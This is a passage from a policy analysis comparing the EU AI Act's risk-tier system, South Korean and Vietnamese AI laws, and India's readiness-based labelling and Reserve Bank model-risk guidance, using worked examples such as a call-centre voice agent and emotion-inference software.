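The bans cover nine practices. One is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. Others include predicting from someone's personality alone that they will commit a crime, and building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet. The text that the Council of the European Union published in 2024 attaches conditions to several of the bans. Police may use live facial recognition in public to search for an abduction victim, but a judge or an independent authority must approve this first. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. The Economic Survey 2025-26 said India might restrict much the same technologies outright.

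General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are hard to sort into risk tiers because they have no single use. The EU therefore regulates them separately, according to their capabilities, as *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, explains. Their developers must write technical documentation and give information to companies that build products on the models. The EU can also designate the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", and their developers must then assess and reduce dangers that could spread across the whole market. A CV-sorting tool that another company builds on a general-purpose model is still a high-risk system, subject to its own requirements.

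### How a system gets its tier

Under the Act, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market (the "provider") decides which tier it belongs to. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the provider first establishes whether the product counts as AI under the law and what its intended purpose is. The provider's own documentation determines the purpose. The same language software can therefore be high-risk when a company sells it for ranking job applicants but not when the company sells it for drafting letters. This gives the EU a definite unit to classify, one system with one stated purpose, whereas MeitY did not specify how broad a "use case" is.

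If the purpose is not a banned one, a system can become high-risk in two ways, which the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out.

One way an AI system can count as high-risk in the EU is through product safety law. This applies if the system is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, or is itself the product, and EU law already requires an outside assessor to check that product before sale. In July 2026 the EU narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance, unless its failure would endanger someone.

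The other is through Annex III of the law, which lists sensitive uses in areas including hiring, education, credit, public benefits, critical infrastructure and biometric identification. A provider can still argue that a listed system poses no significant risk because it only does a narrow procedural task, tidies up work that a person has finished, prepares for a decision that someone else will make, or looks for departures from past decisions without replacing human review. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption.

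Suppose one company sells software that ranks applicants by their likely performance, and another sells software that converts CVs into a standard format. Both are used in recruitment, which is on the list. The ranking tool profiles people, so it is high-risk. The converter does a narrow procedural task, so its provider can classify it as not high-risk. The provider must still write down the reasons before putting it on sale and register it in an EU database.

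Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, a national market surveillance authority (which checks whether products on sale are safe) can examine the system, reclassify it and order the provider to comply. A provider that chose the lower tier to get around the rules also faces a fine.

The Commission can add uses to the list without a new law, provided they fall within an area already on it and are at least as risky as the uses already there. It has to consider how many people the system could affect, whether they can opt out, how much power the deployer has over them, whether the harm can be reversed and the likely benefits. The criteria do not include the number of jobs a system might replace, and the EU has no risk tier for software that eliminates jobs, although it does regulate software used to select job applicants.

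### What a high-risk provider must do

For the company selling the applicant-ranking tool, the main duties are these:

1. Identify the risks to people's health, safety and rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. Reduce them until what remains is acceptable, and repeat the exercise for as long as the system is in use.
2. Train and test the system on data that are relevant, representative enough of the people it will judge and suited to the place where it will run, and look for biases in them.
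3. Test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
4. Write technical documentation, make the system keep automatic logs, and give deployers instructions that state its accuracy and known limits.
5. Design it so that a recruiter can understand its limits, overrule a ranking and stop the system, and stays alert to the temptation to accept every ranking without thinking.
6. Run a quality management system, which means written procedures and named responsibilities for all of this.
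7. Assess whether the system meets the requirements, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark that European products carry, and register the system.

After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs, correct faults and report serious incidents. Deployers have duties too. People affected by a high-risk system can complain to the authorities and, in some cases, demand an explanation of the decision.

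Some of these duties resemble the AIGEG's readiness tests. The data requirement is considerably stricter than MeitY's test of "data availability", and human oversight is impossible without skilled people to do it. But the EU applies these duties to one provider's system at a time. A company with poor data has to fix them, and a competitor with good data can go ahead, whereas a national "defer" label might stop both.

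The provider of the ranking tool would carry out the step 7 assessment itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. High-risk AI in products such as medical devices follows the product's existing assessment procedure.

### Enforcement and fines

National authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and have a model withdrawn. The 2026 amendments also put it in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises and impose fines, and companies can challenge its decisions at the EU's Court of Justice.

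The law sets three maximum fines for AI systems, and *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives them in their amended form. Each maximum is a fixed sum or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. The last two columns apply the maximums to two invented companies.

| Breach | Maximum fine | Large company, turnover €2 billion | Small company, turnover €10 million |
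|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €700,000 |
| High-risk or transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €300,000 |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €100,000 |

### What applies in December 2026

The duties on high-risk systems, which make up most of what a provider must do under the Act, do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through the amending law, the "digital omnibus", which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties on listed uses were due to begin. The dates below are from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

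| Rules | Start date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | In force |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | In force |
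| High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from August 2027 |

Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that European banks must already tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. But providers of credit-scoring systems have another year before the high-risk duties apply.

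High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. A company that launches its applicant-ranking tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design after the deadline without meeting the requirements, which gives providers a reason to launch before then.

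### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea and Vietnam have both adopted risk-based laws since the EU did, with lighter penalties or simpler tiers.

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Its central category is "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring, lending and public services. Operators of these systems must manage risks, provide for human oversight, keep records and be able to explain results as far as technically possible. The act also sets disclosure duties for generative AI and safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

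Unlike the EU's law, South Korea's has no list of banned practices, and it caps fines at 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the science ministry to confirm its status. This offers more certainty than having companies classify their own systems, but makes more work for the ministry. The law also includes support for the AI industry.

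Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems into three risk tiers and separately prohibits certain acts. A system is high-risk if it could do significant harm to life, health, legal rights or national security, and medium-risk if it could mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. The rest are low-risk. As in the EU, providers classify their own systems, but they must notify the science ministry before putting medium- or high-risk ones into use. The prime minister decides which high-risk systems need outside certification.

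Systems already running in Vietnam when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance. The legislature gave these three sectors more time even though they are among those where mistakes matter most, presumably because compliance is harder there. Both countries' laws are too new for anyone to know whether the lighter approach protects people as well as the EU's is meant to.

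### Why supporters prefer risk tiers

The European Commission argues that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, so someone who is refused a job or a benefit may not be able to tell whether the refusal was unfair. A company that sells a bad product soon loses its buyers, but rejected applicants can't switch to another ranking tool because they are not the customers of the company that made it. The Commission says that existing law does not deal adequately with this problem, and that most AI systems pose little or no risk and can be left alone.

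This is a strong argument for controlling uses such as hiring and credit, and it holds even when a country is ready for AI. A country could have excellent data, well-trained recruiters and plenty of spare jobs, and still have a ranking tool that treats women unfairly. The AIGEG's test of "legal frameworks" might cover some of this, but only if its members chose to read the test that way.

Supporters also value risk categories that are set in law. A company can read the list before it invests, and so can a rejected applicant's lawyer. The government cannot informally move a favoured company's product into a lower tier. The AIGEG's mandate guarantees neither published labels nor a right of appeal. India could guarantee both without adopting risk tiers, since a readiness test can also be written into law. But the EU has already put its categories into law, and the resulting rights to complain,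 demand an explanation and go to court are a real advantage over the AIGEG's current mandate.

Self-classification also makes it possible to cover a very large number of products. In India, government bodies alone have listed 762 problems that AI might solve, and companies would add many more. Under the EU's approach, each provider classifies its own systems, and the authorities can concentrate on doubtful cases. The provider also usually knows more about its system than officials do.

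The law can adapt to new harms, though not always quickly. "Nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images, spread after the EU wrote its original list of bans, so it added a ninth ban in the omnibus to cover them. The Commission must review the bans and the high-risk list every year, which gives the EU a regular chance to update the categories for uses that nobody foresaw in 2024.

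### Cost, delay and doubtful cases

The EU's high-risk duties have never applied, so nobody can measure how much harm they prevent. The available evidence covers how hard it has been to prepare for them, and it is mostly unfavourable.

The Commission estimated in its 2021 impact assessment that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, or around 4% of its price. Checking that the system complied could add €3,000 to €7,500. Five years later, the European Union conceded in the omnibus that the burden was "heavier than expected", and blamed late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. It simplified the paperwork for smaller companies and softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so employers must now support training but need not guarantee a particular level of knowledge. Clancy found that banks welcomed the postponement,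 but this is weak evidence about cost, because they would probably have welcomed it even if the duties were cheap.

Standards matter because the law's requirements are general. For example, a provider must make its system appropriately accurate, but needs a technical standard to know what that means in practice. If it follows an official European standard, the authorities presume that it complies with the law. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, when the European Parliament noted that the rest were still in development.

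Guidance on classification was also late. The law required the Commission to publish guidelines, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, by 2 February 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a public consultation on the draft stayed open until 23 July. Under the original timetable, companies would have had to comply ten days after it closed.

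Supporters can fairly reply that the delay is a fault in how the EU carried out the law and does not discredit sorting by risk. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, noted in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the amendments kept the risk-based approach and mainly changed deadlines and supervision. The delay is still a warning to other countries. Risk tiers with detailed duties need standards, trained assessors and working authorities. Even with its long experience of product regulation, the EU did not have these ready in time and had to postpone the rules. India would face the same problem if it copied the high-risk tier in full, which is a reason to look at simpler versions such as South Korea's.

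Unclear boundaries between risk categories are harder to attribute to the timetable. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft law. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been between 18% and 58%, while the Commission had assumed 5% to 15%. The sample consisted of selected business uses, so the percentages do not describe AI systems in general. Still, so many unclear cases suggest that the draft was difficult to apply.

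The law has changed since then. The final version included the exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks, the omnibus clarified what counts as a safety component, and the draft guidelines add worked examples. These changes should settle many of the cases that appliedAI could not classify, though some of the new wording also needs interpretation. A tool that summarises applications for a recruiter might only prepare for the decision, or it might strongly influence it by leaving out a candidate's best qualification. The guidelines will not be binding, and the Court of Justice has the final word, as datalawgy points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Companies may wait years for a ruling on a particular kind of system.

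Even so, the EU's rules leave companies less uncertain than the AIGEG's mandate does. A European provider may not know whether its summarising tool "materially" influences hiring, but it knows which question to answer, who can challenge the answer and what the penalty might be. An Indian company has no such guide to how the AIGEG would label its product.

Self-classification gives providers a financial reason to choose the lower tier. Fines discourage deliberate misclassification only if an authority is likely to notice it. Because companies must register exempt systems, authorities can see who has claimed the exemption and ask for the written reasons. But a company that wrongly decides its product is not on the list leaves no such record. Authorities would have to find that product through complaints or their own checks, which takes staff and technical knowledge. Slow progress in setting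 up those authorities was one of the EU's reasons for the postponement.

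## The case for leaving deployment to firms and sector regulators

Sorting AI uses by readiness or risk requires a central authority to set categories for every industry. Some Indian officials and advisers have preferred to do without such an authority. A bank knows what its loan software does and how good its records are, and the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) knows how banks tend to fail. A group of ten senior officials is unlikely to know either as well. On this view, companies should choose which AI to use, and each industry's regulator should hold them responsible for the results.

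The government held a similar position throughout 2025, but in October 2026 Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

### The government's position in 2025

The AI Governance Guidelines, which Ravindran's committee wrote, review Indian law in areas such as data protection, consumer protection, employment and crime, and conclude that existing law could deal with many of the risks of AI. On this view, a company that cheats a customer should answer for it under consumer law, whether it used a salesperson or a chatbot.

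The committee wanted companies to voluntarily adopt codes and standards, give people a way to complain, and publish reports on the risks their systems pose in India. It told regulators to act first on "real and present harm" or threats to "life, livelihood or well-being", and to choose the least burdensome tool that would work. According to MeitY, regulators were to avoid "mandatory approvals, licensing conditions" and similar requirements unless necessary.

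The committee recommended a national classification of AI risks based on evidence of harm in India, with special attention to vulnerable groups such as children and the women whom deepfakes disproportionately target. A national database of AI incidents would supply the evidence, and sector regulators would contribute to the framework. The centre would study and classify risks, but the committee did not propose that it decide which uses could go ahead.

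The committee also acknowledged the weaknesses of this approach. Nobody can enforce a voluntary commitment in court, and Indian law does not make clear how developers, deployers and users should share liability. Its action plan therefore included amending laws in the medium term and adopting new ones later to deal with emerging risks.

The government publicly defended this approach in December 2025. S. Krishnan, then MeitY's secretary, told an industry meeting on 16 December that he preferred to avoid new AI laws unless they were "absolutely necessary", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025). Three days later Prasada, the junior minister, said in a statement to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that a "new horizontal AI law", meaning one that covers every sector, "is not required at this stage". The Press Information Bureau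 published the official text as *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025).

The title of that release overstates what the non-binding Guidelines can do. In a statement, Prasada acknowledged that they create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies. Any binding restriction on high-risk AI has to come from existing law or a sector regulator, so the approach can work only as well as the regulators do.

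### The Reserve Bank's framework

The RBI has one of the most detailed AI frameworks of any Indian regulator. In December 2024 it announced a committee to develop a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence, or FREE-AI. Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay, chaired the committee. Its eight members included Ravindran, a MeitY official, an HDFC Bank executive and a security researcher from Microsoft India, but nobody representing bank staff or borrowers. The committee's report, which the RBI published in August 2025, sets out seven principles. Ravindran's other committee used the same seven in the national Guidelines three months later, so the central government borrowed from a sector regulator.

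The RBI could also find out how banks were using AI. It surveyed 612 banks and other financial institutions, which held close to 90% of the assets in the groups it covered, and found that 127 were using or developing AI, but none of the smallest urban co-operative banks were. In a second survey, of 76 firms, and in interviews with technology chiefs at 55 of them, companies said that they lacked skilled staff, good data, computing power and legal certainty, and that AI was expensive. Many were experimenting with generative AI but hesitated to use it for services to customers, because the data were sensitive and the systems could be biased or hard to explain.

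Data, skills and law are three of the AIGEG's four readiness tests, and in 2025 banks were already holding back on AI when they thought they fell short on them. This is good evidence for letting companies decide. Readiness also varied greatly between banks, so a single national label for "AI in lending" would have been too strict for some or too lax for others.

But banks did not always control the problems they knew about. Most of the 127 institutions using or developing AI lacked basic safeguards.

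| Safeguard | Share of the 127 institutions |
|---|---|
| Checking models for bias and unfairness | 35% |
| Keeping a person involved in decisions | 28% |
| Watching for changes in the data or the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Keeping audit logs | 18% |
| Using tools that help explain a model's results | 15% |
| Auditing models regularly | 14% |

Even the institutions that checked for bias did so only while developing a system. In the second survey, 85% of respondents wanted a regulatory framework, which suggests few financial firms wanted the RBI to leave them entirely alone.

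The FREE-AI committee made 26 recommendations. The one closest to the AIGEG's task is that each institution's board should approve an AI policy and sort the institution's own uses by risk. The committee suggested three levels:

| Risk | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Summarising documents, sorting emails |
| Medium | Chatbots and fraud detection, where AI gives preliminary assistance |
| High | Deciding on credit, or acting autonomously to deal with customers or move their money |

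The committee wanted institutions to test medium- and high-risk systems for weaknesses at least twice a year, and to keep an inventory of all their AI systems for supervisors to inspect. The RBI would combine this information into an anonymised record of AI use across the financial sector.

If a bank's AI harmed a customer, the bank would have to pay compensation. But the committee recommended that supervisors be lenient about a first failure if the bank had followed the safeguards and corrected the problem. It also wanted lighter compliance for AI that brings excluded people into the financial system, for example through loans under 100,000 rupees. A banking regulator is well placed to make these judgements, though first-time borrowers may be the customers least able to contest a bad decision.

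### From recommendations to guidance

The RBI took up part of this work in June 2026 by publishing draft guidance on the models financial institutions use. The RBI traced the draft to proposals on credit models from August 2024 and to the FREE-AI report. The final version came out on 3 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). The details below are from the June draft, the RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026).

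The draft defines "model" broadly. Even a spreadsheet counts if a bank uses it to set the interest rates it charges, so a bank can't escape scrutiny by arguing that its software isn't AI.

Suppose a bank wants an AI system to approve personal loans. It would go through these steps:

1. The bank writes down why it wants the system, and weighs the benefits against costs such as unfair treatment of customers.
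2. People independent of the developers test it, even if the bank bought it from a supplier that had already done so.
3. The bank gives it a risk tier. This depends on how much the business and its customers rely on the system, how hard it is to understand and how far it acts on its own.
4. If the tier is high, as it probably would be here, the board's risk committee reads the test report and decides whether to approve the system.
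5. Once the system is running, staff monitor it and can overrule it or shut it down. The bank reviews the tier at least once a year.

The RBI also addressed how to combine several scores into one result, which MeitY had left open. It told banks not to let a good score on one factor cancel out a bad score on another. A simple system that thousands of loans depend on should not get a low tier just because it is simple.

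The draft has no "defer" label, but under it banks should use AI only where they can manage the risks. Like the EU's rules, this holds back an unprepared company without stopping its competitors.

In its *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), one of the industry bodies on TPEC, welcomed the draft and declared that "the era of informal AI adoption is over". That may be premature, because the RBI wrote the document as guidance, mostly describing what banks "should" do, and its formal directions take precedence wherever the two conflict. EconoTimes reported that more requirements for AI might follow, but that the RBI had given no timetable.

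In July 2026 the RBI also proposed data governance rules under which banks would appoint people responsible for their data, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to appoint data owners, data stewards, data custodians* (2026). The RBI is also encouraging banks to adopt AI. Its governor, Sanjay Malhotra, told bankers in August that AI would define this decade as liberalisation had defined the 1990s, and urged them to shape their use of it "with intent", as Prokerala's *AI can make more Indians bankable, to shape this decade of banking* (2026) reported.

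In November, C. S. Setty, the chairman of the State Bank of India, called for clear permissions, transaction limits, audit trails and human oversight, according to Business Standard's *AI errors could pose cascading risks to financial institutions* (2026). A bank can set some of these controls, such as a limit on how much money an AI system can move, more sensibly than a national committee can.

The securities regulator consulted in June 2025 on guidelines for AI in stock markets, and the insurance regulator enforces technology and risk-management rules for insurers.

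### Objections to choosing centrally

Most of the advisers who preferred sector oversight wrote before anyone had proposed the labels "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", but several of their arguments also apply to those labels.

One argument is that the central government knows too little about individual sectors. Ravindran's committee left it to the relevant regulator to decide whether a problem needed a binding rule, a technical standard or only advice. The FREE-AI committee warned that even within finance a "one-size-fits-all framework" could stifle useful AI or fail to protect vulnerable people. A label covering hospitals, farms and banks across India would be much cruder than a rule for banks. The Economic Survey 2025-26 also favoured a "bottom-up" strategy with different approaches for different sectors, in the same chapter that proposed the three labels. But it called for the sectors to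 work under "a single vision", so the strategy and the labels were probably meant to be compatible.

Ravindran's committee also advised regulators against making companies seek approvals or licences. This objection would apply equally to the AIGEG if companies needed a "deploy" label before using a system, but it would be much weaker if the labels were only advisory.

The committee also warned that AI was changing so fast that regulators would struggle to keep their rules up to date. This is a problem for a central list, because a use that deserved "defer" in April might be ready by December. But sector regulators are not necessarily quick either. The RBI took almost 16 months to go from the FREE-AI report to final guidance on models, and 28 months from its first draft on credit models, while AI systems improved greatly.

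### What sector regulators miss

The main weakness of sector oversight is that nobody is responsible for jobs across the economy. The RBI's draft lists the business, customers, complexity and autonomy among the factors that determine a model's risk tier, but not the number of employees it might replace. This omission is reasonable for a bank regulator, whose job is to keep banks sound and make sure they treat customers fairly, and cutting the wage bill may even make a bank look safer.

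If a bank used the AI voice agent discussed earlier to handle customers' calls autonomously, the FREE-AI committee's examples would put it in the high-risk group. The board would examine whether the agent gave wrong answers or moved money by mistake, but it could then approve the system without considering what would happen to the call-centre staff.

The problem is worse when several industries automate similar work at once. Suppose banks, insurers and telecoms companies each replace 20,000 call-centre workers in the same few cities. Each regulator sees a modest change in its own industry, but 60,000 people are looking for similar jobs in the same places. Only a body that looks across industries would foresee this, and the AIGEG has that task.

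Krishnan answered in December 2025 that AI would make some roles obsolete but also create new opportunities, according to Storyboard18's *India unlikely to rush new AI regulations* (2025). He may be right, but the new jobs could come too late for the displaced workers, which was Nageswaran's concern. The Guidelines' mention of "livelihood" might allow a regulator to consider job losses, but it does not require any regulator to add them up.

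Some uses, such as a retailer's customer-service AI, also have no sector regulator to check them as the RBI checks a bank's models. Companies that serve many industries are a particular problem. If a call centre works for a bank, an airline and an online shop, the RBI can influence only the work for the bank, mainly through the bank's contract. The FREE-AI committee found that existing outsourcing rules did not explicitly cover AI risks in such contracts.

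India could fill some of these gaps without sorting every use centrally. A general law could set minimum duties for companies that have no regulator. The AIGEG could leave data, skills and most legal questions to companies and regulators, and concentrate on uses likely to displace many workers in several industries at once. It would then have far fewer cases to consider, and would judge the one part of readiness that companies have little reason to judge themselves.

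## Where readiness and risk give different answers

Readiness concerns whether a country can absorb a use of AI, while risk concerns whom the use could harm. The two can overlap, as with an X-ray tool that is both unready and dangerous because it was trained on poor data. But a use can harm people even when the country is ready for it, and a country may be unready for a use that is almost harmless.

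### Four uses compared

The table below applies MeitY's four readiness tests to four uses: software that infers workers' emotions from their faces or voices, AI that reads medical images, an app that identifies crop pests and advises farmers, and the call-centre agent from the earlier example. The AIGEG has not published a method, so the questions are an interpretation of MeitY's wording.

| Use | Data availability | Skills | Legal frameworks | Capacity for labour adjustment |
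|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring workers' emotions | Are there enough recordings of Indian workers? | Can employers run the software? | Does the law allow this kind of monitoring? | Would anyone lose work? |
| Reading medical images | Are there digital images from similar patients and machines? | Can staff spot a mistake and overrule it? | Who is liable for a missed tumour? | Would radiologists or technicians lose work? |
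| Crop-pest advice | Are there labelled photographs of local pests? | Can farmers use the app and judge its advice? | Who is responsible if a farmer sprays the wrong chemical? | Would agricultural advisers lose work? |
| Call-centre agent | Are there recorded calls in the customers' languages? | Can staff supervise it and take over difficult calls? | Who pays if a wrong answer costs a customer money? | Where would the displaced staff find jobs? |

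The next table compares the likely answers with how the EU treats the same uses. The labels are also an interpretation, based on the assumption that a serious gap on any one test holds a use back.

| Use | EU provision | EU treatment | Likely readiness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring workers' emotions | Article 5(1)(f) | Ban, except for medical or safety reasons | "Deploy", unless the group finds a gap in the law |
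| Reading medical images | Article 6(1) and Annex I | High-risk if device law requires an outside assessor | "Pilot", because data and skills vary between hospitals |
| Crop-pest advice | Article 50(1) if it is a chatbot, otherwise none | Duty to disclose AI, or no specific duty | "Deploy" for crops with good local data, "pilot" for others |
| Call-centre agent | Article 50(1) | Duty to tell callers that they are talking to AI | "Defer" if the staff have few other jobs to go to |

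The two methods give the most similar answers on medical imaging. Mondaq's *Stakeholder input will influence guidelines for AI Act implementation in healthcare* gives a diagnostic tool built into an MRI scanner as a likely example of a high-risk system. Under both methods, officials would look at the tool's data and at the people supervising it.

A product has the same risk tier in every EU hospital, but readiness depends on the hospital. This is a problem in India, where some of the most useful tools are meant for places with few specialists. The Economic Survey 2025-26 describes portable devices that use AI to screen for oral cancer at primary health centres in eastern India. A strict test of staff skills could keep such a device out of the clinics that need it most. A pilot in which a specialist elsewhere checks the results would make more sense than waiting for every clinic to hire one.

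Crop-pest advice can be fairly safe by the EU's standards and still not be ready for use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI built into regulated farm machines may count as a safety component if it decides where to spray chemicals, because a mistake could endanger people nearby, but normally does not if it forecasts yields or plans irrigation. High-risk duties would usually not apply to an app that only gives advice, even if its developer had never tested it on the crops its users grow.

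The European Commission also excludes "purely financial loss" when it explains what makes a component dangerous. That is reasonable for product safety law, but an Indian smallholder who follows bad advice from an AI tool could lose a season's income. MeitY's data test might catch the problem if the AIGEG required data on local crops. India could also count such losses in a risk system of its own, since it doesn't have to copy the EU's list of harms.

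### Where readiness is stricter

Readiness is the stricter method for the call-centre agent, because lost jobs do not affect an AI system's risk tier in the EU. The EU treats some workplace AI as high-risk partly because of its effects on workers' livelihoods, and the European Commission includes systems that decide on dismissals and redundancies in this category. But these rules cover AI that makes decisions about workers, not AI that does their jobs.

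If a call centre with 200 employees uses AI to choose 50 of them for redundancy, that AI is high-risk. If it instead buys a voice agent and dismisses all 200, the agent's developer only has to make sure callers know they are talking to a machine.

Other features can move the voice agent into a higher tier. If it detects anger in a caller's voice to decide when to pass the call to a person, the European Commission considers it high-risk because it infers emotions from biometric data. If the company uses the same software on its own staff, the ban applies.

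It makes sense to leave job losses out of a product's risk tier, because a developer can test whether its system treats people unfairly but cannot know how many staff each customer will dismiss or how many vacancies there are nearby. One company may use the voice agent to answer calls at night, and another may use it to close an office. The EU also leaves its member states free to give workers stronger protection. So the AI Act's omission of job losses does not show that they are unimportant. A government has to deal with them in some other way, and India's labour test is one attempt to do so.

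### Where readiness is looser

MeitY's tests are much weaker when an AI system does harm by working as intended. A hospital can reduce the risk of missing a tumour with better data and better-trained staff. The same improvements would make software for watching workers cheaper and more effective, which may be what the workers fear.

Emotion inference could pass three of the four tests fairly easily. Employers can record their staff, software companies can supply the system, and few people would lose their jobs to it. But passing the data test would not show that the software works. The European Commission cites serious doubts about the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the same person may express them differently from day to day. An employer could have thousands of hours of recordings and still have no reliable way to tell whether a worker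 was angry or just concentrating.

The remaining test is "legal frameworks". If the AIGEG only checks whether a law forbids the use, a gap in the law helps the software pass. If it checks whether the law protects the people affected, the same gap is a reason to wait. Even then, the natural label would be "defer", and the use could go ahead once India passed some rules on consent and data storage.

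In the EU, by contrast, a use covered by its ban is unlawful whatever safeguards the developer or employer adds. The ban has an exception for medical and safety purposes. It also does not cover software that infers mood from written text, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*. An employer could therefore scan staff messages for signs of discontent without breaking this ban, although the system might still be high-risk if the employer used it to evaluate people.

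There is also little evidence yet of what the EU's bans achieve. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action a year after the bans took effect in February 2025. Companies may have dropped the forbidden uses, or authorities may not have found them.

### The uses the Economic Survey wanted to restrict

The Economic Survey 2025-26, which proposed the three labels, does not expect readiness to settle every case. Paragraph 14.88 gives five examples of AI uses that India might restrict outright: predictive policing, facial recognition, inferring emotions, exploiting people's psychological vulnerabilities, and evaluating and classifying people by their behaviour or personality. The Survey expects these to cause harm whether a company or the government uses them. This matters particularly for policing, because a police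 force with plenty of data, trained officers and no plans to cut jobs could do well on most of MeitY's tests.

The list is less precise than the EU's bans. It names facial recognition as a whole, whereas the EU bans certain ways of building and using it. Read literally, the last item could cover credit scoring based on people's borrowing history, which the EU allows as a high-risk use. India would have to define each item much more carefully before it could enforce a ban.

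MeitY included no such list in the AIGEG's classification task. It separately tasked the group with studying emerging risks and gaps in the law, so the group can consider harm, but the group does not have to do so before it labels a use "deploy".

The economists wanted the AI Safety Institute to set the boundaries for unacceptable uses, so their readiness test did not need to cover every harm. MeitY gave the AIGEG the readiness test but not those boundaries.

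### Combining the two methods

The Economic Survey 2025-26 contains most of what a combined system would need. Besides the labels and the list of restricted uses, it recommends duties for AI firms that increase with risk. It does not join these into one procedure, but they fit together fairly easily:

1. Check whether the use is on a published list of prohibited uses. If it is, reject it without assessing readiness.
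2. Decide which safeguards the use needs, according to the harm it could do.
3. Assess readiness, to decide where and how fast the use can spread.

Under this procedure, India would prohibit using AI to infer workers' emotions. AI for medical images would need testing and human oversight, and would start with pilots in hospitals that could provide both. The crop-pest app would need few safeguards and could spread crop by crop as local data became available. The call-centre agent would have to identify itself as AI, and companies could use it either for all calls or only for those that nobody answers now, depending on the result of the labour test.

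The OECD suggests in *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* that governments can begin their own use of AI with low-risk tasks and with data that they already hold or that are open to everyone. Its example is Finland's shared centre for government finance and personnel work, which automated simple office routines before moving towards machine learning. The advice reflects both harm and readiness, but it covers where to start, not how to sort uses across an economy.

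Adding harm to the readiness tests as a fifth score would be a mistake. Suppose emotion inference scores 3 for data, 3 for skills, 1 for law and 3 for labour, on the same invented scale as before. The average is 2.5, which means "deploy". A harm score of 0, the worst possible, lowers the average only to 2.0, which still means "deploy". A prohibition has to be applied before the readiness tests because no amount of data or skill should outweigh it.

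The economists' roadmap leaves formal risk-based regulation until the second stage, after early experiments, but the same chapter says regulation and safety must evolve "in parallel with deployment, not in its aftermath". If the AIGEG starts issuing "deploy" labels before there are any rules on harm, deployment will get ahead of regulation.

The European Commission proposed tying the start of the EU's duties for high-risk AI to readiness, but the final law set fixed dates, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but they can arrive before the necessary standards are ready. Prohibitions depend less on technical standards, so India could start with a short, well-defined list of prohibited uses, as the EU did. Parliament or a regulator would have to make the list binding.

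Combining the methods would mean more work, but the AIGEG, which already has too many possible cases, would not have to do all of it. Companies could take the first step by checking their own products against the list, and regulators could take the second for their industries. The AIGEG would then take only the third step, and only for uses that could displace many workers or that depend on data and skills much of the country lacks.

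## Whether effects on jobs can be judged before deployment

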